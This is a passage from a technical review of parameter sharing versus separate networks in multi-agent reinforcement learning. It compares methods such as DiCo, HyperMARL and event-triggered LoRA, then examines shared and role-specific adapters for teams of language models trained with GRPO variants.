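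Tessera and colleagues had trouble finding good targets for DiCo in navigation. With four or eight agents that did not all have the same goal, the best setting in their search was always −1, ahead of targets between 1.2 and 4.8. SND cannot be negative, so this setting presumably turns the constraint off.

### Changing roles during an episode

HyperMARL and DiCo tie each behaviour to one agent for a whole episode. Büchi and colleagues designed a task in which this fails. A team has to pass through a door that stays open only while an agent holds down a pressure plate. Once the others are through, one of them must hold down a second plate on the far side so that the first agent can follow. The first agent therefore has to wait at its plate, then leave once the second plate is held down.

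Their method assigns behaviours again whenever a particular event occurs, such as a door opening, an agent leaving the team or a sensor detecting a target. A hypernetwork then receives all agents' observations, a code for the event and a target for diversity. For each agent it outputs two small matrices, $C_m$ and $D_m$, which adjust the last layer of a shared policy:

$$z_m(o) = W \phi(o) + \alpha\, D_m C_m\, \phi(o)$$

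Here $\phi(o)$ is the output of the last hidden layer, $W$ is common to all agents, and $z_m$ determines the action probabilities. This kind of small adjustment is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It stays fixed until the next event, so it also serves as a simple memory of what stage the task has reached.

The factor $\alpha$ keeps diversity at the target, as $\lambda$ does in DiCo. But Büchi and colleagues measure the distance between behaviours in use across many parallel simulations, regardless of which agent uses them. SND could miss some of this variety. For example, if both agents search and then both carry, their policies are identical at every moment, although the team uses two behaviours.

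The method completed at least 95% of episodes in navigation, dispersion, a package-pushing task and football. In football, the completion rates of all the baselines, including DiCo and HyperMARL, were close to zero. It was also the only method tested that solved the pressure-plate task. When it could assign behaviours only once, at the start, the last agent stayed stuck behind the door. The method also worked with team sizes that were not used in training. Its completion rate was stable over target diversities that differed by a factor of roughly 100, although the range of suitable targets was different for each task.

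Someone has to define the events in advance, and the hypernetwork needs every agent's observations whenever one occurs. Execution is therefore not fully decentralised, unlike in HyperMARL, where trained agents need only their own observations. Some of the advantage may come from this extra information rather than the timing of the changes. The scaling by $\alpha$ is exact only for continuous actions, under some assumptions about the policy, and would be approximate for discrete ones.

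### Costs, settings and conflicting rankings

The table compares each method's parameters with those of one fully shared network.

| Method | Extra parameters | Settings to choose | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SePS | one more network per additional group | number of groups | a few fixed types of agent with different rewards or abilities |
| Kaleidoscope | one threshold per weight for each agent | strength of diversity term, how often to reset weights | small teams with overlapping skills |
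| Prism | about one more matrix per layer, plus a short mask for each agent | proportion of common strengths, strength of two added terms | large teams with little memory |
| GradPS | copies of some units | conflict threshold, number of groups | conflict concentrated in a few units |
| HyperMARL | a large generator, little more per agent in the nonlinear version | embedding size, width of generator | fixed roles, including for identical agents |
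| Identity-based reward | usually a network that recognises agents | size of bonus | identical agents that need different roles |
| DiCo | one deviation network per agent | target diversity | continuous control with a known need for difference |
| Event-triggered behaviour | a generator of small adjustments | events, target diversity, size of adjustments | roles that change during an episode |

The papers disagree on which methods work best. Tessera and colleagues found that HyperMARL matched separate networks on the dispersion task, but Büchi and colleagues found that it almost completely failed there. The two groups may have run quite different versions of the task, since Tessera and colleagues used discrete actions and the event-triggered method is designed for continuous ones.

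In the foraging experiments by Christianos and colleagues, SePS collected 97% of the food, compared with 91% for full sharing with an ID. SePS did poorly at foraging in *Prism*, which the paper attributes to its dependence on early data. The number of groups may also have mattered. Christianos and colleagues used twelve agents of several levels, while the *Prism* experiment divided three agents into two groups, so one agent had to learn alone.

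Results differ between papers even when comparing separate networks with full sharing. Li and colleagues found that sharing with IDs generally beat separate networks, with a four-agent ant as the only exception. *Prism* reports that separate networks beat full sharing in multi-agent MuJoCo, although it used the same learning algorithm and network configurations as Li and colleagues.

Uneven tuning makes these rankings harder to interpret. When comparing HyperMARL with SePS, Tessera and colleagues tuned HyperMARL's learning rate and width for each scenario but ran SePS with its published settings, which had been tuned for the same family of tasks rather than for each scenario. *Prism* tuned its own settings for each benchmark, while the clustering methods used two or three groups throughout. Büchi and colleagues searched for the best diversity target for DiCo on each task, which makes its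 weak results in football more convincing. Most of the experiments used only three to five random seeds, and none of the papers tested all the methods on the same tasks.

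## One language model or several for a team of agents

As with a team of robots, a developer can train one set of weights to play every role in a team of language models, or give each role its own weights. One agent might search for documents while another writes the answer, or several might solve a problem separately while a judge chooses the final answer. The main difference from the warehouse is that a language model can already do much of its job before this training begins.

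### Prompts as IDs and adapters as separate networks

If all the agents share one set of weights, a prompt can set each agent's role, such as an instruction to write tests for a program. This is full parameter sharing with text as the agent ID.

With separate weights, each role could have a complete copy of the model, but copies are expensive. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times as much. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Büchi and colleagues used to adjust a shared policy, is much cheaper. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer uses

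$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

where the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix and a rank of 64, this means training 524,288 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The trained matrices form an *adapter*. A team can keep one frozen model in memory and give each role its own adapter, and the roles cannot interfere with one another through the frozen weights because those never change.

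*ExRole* (2026) trains one shared adapter but switches on different parts of it for each role, much as Kaleidoscope's masks do in an ordinary network.

In most of this research, "separate" means separate for each role rather than for each agent. Three solvers with the same instructions usually share an adapter, just as similar robots share parameters in selective parameter sharing.

### Comparing samples instead of training a critic

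A critic for a language model is usually another large network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for training agents, does without one. The model makes $N$ attempts at the same task, and the advantage of attempt $i$ depends on how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

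Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. The update then uses PPO's clipped ratio. GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage, so it cannot identify which step helped, whereas a good critic could. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

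GRPO calculates an output's advantage by comparing its reward with the rewards of other outputs in its group. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stronger-MAS* that this comparison is fair only between outputs that answer the same prompt. When a coder and a tester take turns, each agent's second prompt contains the first round's code and tests, which differ from one attempt to the next. Grouping outputs by identical prompt then leaves only one output in each group, with an advantage of zero. Their method, AT-GRPO, instead samples four candidate outputs for each role at each turn, compares them with one another, and continues from the best. The reward combines the team's result with the role's own result. On the CodeContests programming benchmark, ordinary GRPO lowered a team's accuracy from 17.6% to 10.3%, while AT-GRPO raised it to 18.1%.

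*Dr. MAS* (2026) makes a simpler change by calculating the reward mean and standard deviation separately for each agent. If a solver's outputs earn 0.3 on average and a checker's earn 0.7, a common mean of 0.5 is a poor baseline for both and adds noise. Separate statistics gave the most stable training and the best final performance of the variants tested.

### Which tasks favour separate models

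Zhao and colleagues used AT-GRPO to compare shared and role-specific policies, starting from Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each team had two roles. A coder worked with a tester on programs, and a reasoner worked with a tool user on mathematics. In puzzles and path planning, a tool user worked with an executor that checked the results and chose the moves. The table gives accuracy in percent.

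| Task | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, separate | 8B, shared | 8B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Code: LiveCodeBench | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| Code: APPS | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| Code: CodeContests | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Maths: AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Maths: AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
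| Maths: OlympiadBench | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Separate policies did better in most rows, but usually by only a few points. In coding, the smaller model gained 2.4 points on average; the paper gives 3.05, which matches the average without APPS. Zhao and colleagues explain that writing code and writing tests are distinct skills, whereas both mathematics roles involve reasoning, so each can learn from the other's data. The smaller model's OlympiadBench result supports this, but the larger model's AIME results are evidence against it. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference between 16.7% and 13.3% is one problem.

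In the path-planning task, the separate policies became highly specialised. When Zhao and colleagues gave each role the other's weights, accuracy fell from 96% to 6%, about the same as for a single untrained model. The shared policy also scored 96%, so one set of weights could learn both roles. The swap therefore doesn't show that specialisation requires separate policies.

Results for mathematics also change with the training method. In *Dr. MAS*, a shared Qwen3-8B model scored 54.8% on AIME 2024 and separate models scored 44.6%, the reverse of the result from Zhao and colleagues. Separate models were slightly ahead on AIME 2025, with 41.5% against 39.4%, and the two arrangements nearly tied on OlympiadBench. Because these differences are so inconsistent, neither paper gives a strong reason to prefer one arrangement for mathematics.

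### Which arrangement learns faster

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a searcher and a generator to answer questions from Wikipedia. The searcher could make up to four searches, and the generator wrote an answer from the retrieved passages. During training, the generator could also decline to answer. The searcher received a reward if its passages were sufficient and the generator did not decline. The generator received one for a correct answer when the passages were sufficient, or for declining when they were not. The searcher learned with PPO and the generator with GRPO.

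With Qwen3-8B, a shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but separate adapters overtook it and the gap kept growing. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the final scores were 46.6% for separate adapters and 45.2% for the shared one. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, they were 39.8% and 38.5%. The shared adapter had rank 64 and the separate ones had rank 32 each, so both setups had the same number of trainable parameters.

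Park and colleagues suggest that sharing helps skills transfer between the roles at first but later causes interference. But for Qwen3-8B, the separate searcher used a fifth of the shared adapter's learning rate to keep training stable, which could by itself explain a slower start and a better finish. Training all the weights instead of adapters also mattered, as a single shared model trained this way averaged 47.2%, more than the separate adapters.

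Another question-answering study found no early advantage for sharing. In *UnityMAS-O*, Yiqun Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a team with five roles: planning, searching, summarising, updating and answering. They used PPO with learned critics and compared one model of 3 billion parameters with four such models, one of which handled both planning and answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, both teams began with an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) of about 0.20. The four models improved slightly faster and reached 0.529, while the single model reached 0.522. Here, sharing saved three models' worth of memory with almost no loss in performance.

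The broadest comparison gives a similar picture of speed. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained three kinds of team on mathematics and code, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

- In the revision workflow, a generator answers and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism.
- In the voting workflow, three voters answer independently and an aggregator selects or combines their answers.
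- In the delegation workflow, an orchestrator makes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

Every role received the same reward, which was 1 if the team's final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Zeng and colleagues used GRPO to train rank-64 adapters, either one for the whole team or one for each role. Separate adapters learned faster in nearly all of the 18 comparisons. Their best accuracy within 300 steps was more than 2 points higher in 13 comparisons, and the shared adapter led by that much in only one. That was the revision workflow on code with the largest model, where the shared adapter reached 38.1% and the separate ones 30.3%. But the separate run ended much earlier, and the difference was within noise at the last step both runs reached. Each combination was trained only once, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

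Separate adapters were also more likely to get worse after improving. In the voting workflow on mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they peaked at 50.9% and fell to 40.7% by step 300, when the shared adapter was at 46.5%. Park and colleagues found the opposite, with separate adapters doing better late in training.

Part of the decline came from how the program divided its data into batches. The voters together produced three batches per training step, so their adapter was updated three times for each update to the aggregator's adapter. When Zeng and colleagues merged the three updates into one, accuracy kept rising until it reached 60.9% at step 470, and it had not clearly declined by step 500.

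### Short outputs can drown out long ones

When the agents are small networks, each usually contributes one action per time step, so each has about equal weight in an update. But language models in different roles can produce outputs of very different lengths. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team, the voters wrote 2,241 tokens on average in mathematics, and the aggregator wrote 163.

Zeng and colleagues averaged the loss over the tokens in each output, and then over the outputs. A voter's long solution and the aggregator's short answer therefore had the same total weight, so each of the aggregator's tokens counted about 14 times as much as a voter's. The aggregator produced a quarter of the outputs but accounted for 76% to 90% of the shared gradient, measured as its share of the sum of the two roles' gradient norms.

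Unequal output lengths probably explain much of the imbalance but not all of it. In a rough calculation where token gradients have equal norms and point in unrelated directions, averaging over $L$ tokens shrinks the norm in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. The gradient from an aggregator output then has a norm $\sqrt{2241/163} \approx 3.7$ times that of a voter's. The summed gradient of three voters has a norm $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times that of one, so the aggregator's share is $3.7/(3.7 + 1.7)$, or about 68%, which is lower than the measured share.

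To test whether this slowed learning, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each output's loss by the average output length for its role, then rescaled the weights to average 1. With the lengths above, each voter output has a weight of about 1.30 and each aggregator output about 0.09. To compare speed, they counted the steps each run needed to reach 90% of the common gain, which is the smaller of the two runs' improvements. In this workflow, that target was an accuracy of roughly 44%.

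| Training of the voting team | Steps to 90% of common gain | Best accuracy by step 300 | Accuracy at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 281 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Shared adapter, reweighted by role | 136 | 49.2 | 34.7 |
| Separate adapters | 109 | 50.9 | 40.7 |

Reweighting made the shared adapter almost as fast as the separate ones, so most of the delay in this workflow did not come from having one set of parameters. The reweighted adapter also declined in the same way after its peak. Reweighting closed only 56% of the early gap in the voters' accuracy and 43% of the gap at the peak, so something else also lowered their accuracy.

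This problem differs from gradient conflict, which depends on the gradients' directions. One role's gradient can dominate another's even when the two are at right angles. Suppose the aggregator's gradient has length 9 and the voters' has length 1. If the program limits the combined step to length 1, the step moves 0.99 in the aggregator's direction and 0.11 in the voters'. This is like the gradient dilution that Loussouarn and colleagues described, but with unequal lengths. Zeng and colleagues limited the gradient's length, and their optimiser, AdamW, also rescales the steps.

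Their measurements suggest that conflict was weak in this team. They calculated how much each role's gradient contributed in the direction of the combined gradient, the measure of harm suggested earlier for small networks. The aggregator contributed 91.5% to 99.1% and the voters 0.9% to 8.5%. Both roles' contributions were positive, so a small step along the combined gradient would have helped both. Together with the gradient shares, these contributions imply that the two gradients were almost at right angles, although noise could hide some conflict.

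The remedies also differ. Reweighting helps a role with a small gradient, but when two roles' gradients point in opposite directions, it only changes which role the update harms. Methods that remove the opposing parts of gradients would do almost nothing for gradients at right angles.

The results on code support the explanation based on output length. The voting team's outputs had similar lengths on code, 832 tokens for the aggregator and 875 for the voters, and the aggregator accounted for 15% to 33% of the gradient, close to the quarter of the outputs it produced. But a large share of the gradient does not always lower the final result. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the aggregator accounted for 54% to 78% of the gradient in mathematics, yet shared and separate adapters reached almost the same peak.

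### What a pretrained model changes

The main benefit of sharing parameters in small networks is faster learning, and this mostly does not carry over to language models. Pooling experience helped the warehouse robots because their rewards were rare. Rewards were less rare for the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team, which already solved 31% of its mathematics problems before training. Its voters also produced 1,536 outputs per training step, and sharing an adapter with the aggregator added only 512 more, which came from a different task.

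Specialisation is also easier to start with a pretrained language model, because it already behaves differently when prompted for a test instead of a program. Small networks with one-hot IDs begin with nearly identical policies and have to learn different roles during training. This may be why one shared language model learned both path-planning roles, whereas small networks with IDs often failed to divide up much simpler tasks.

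The limit on agents with identical inputs does apply to language models. Like robots that share a network without IDs, three voters with the same prompt and adapter can differ only by chance. On mathematics problems, Zeng and colleagues found that the voters disagreed about whether an answer was right only 1.04 times as often as independent attempts would, so there was little sign that they had learned to try different approaches.

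Unlike small networks, a single pretrained model can also be trained to solve problems alone and then used in every role. The table compares this approach with team training on mathematics, using each method's best accuracy within 300 steps.

| Workflow and model size | Untrained | Shared adapter | Separate adapters | One model trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, 1.7B | 28.7 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
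| Revision, 4B | 48.2 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
| Voting, 1.7B | 31.2 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Voting, 4B | 53.0 | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Delegation, 1.7B | 32.1 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Delegation, 4B | 54.8 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 |

In voting and delegation, the model trained alone matched or beat the teams trained by either method. Only the revision team with separate adapters did clearly better, and its roles had learned to depend on each other. The generator often hit the 5,120-token limit on answers, so the evaluator learned to send unfinished answers back and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. The team's advantage came partly from this extra space. With a limit of 15,360 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model trained alone scored 76.3% in a single response, slightly more than the revision team.
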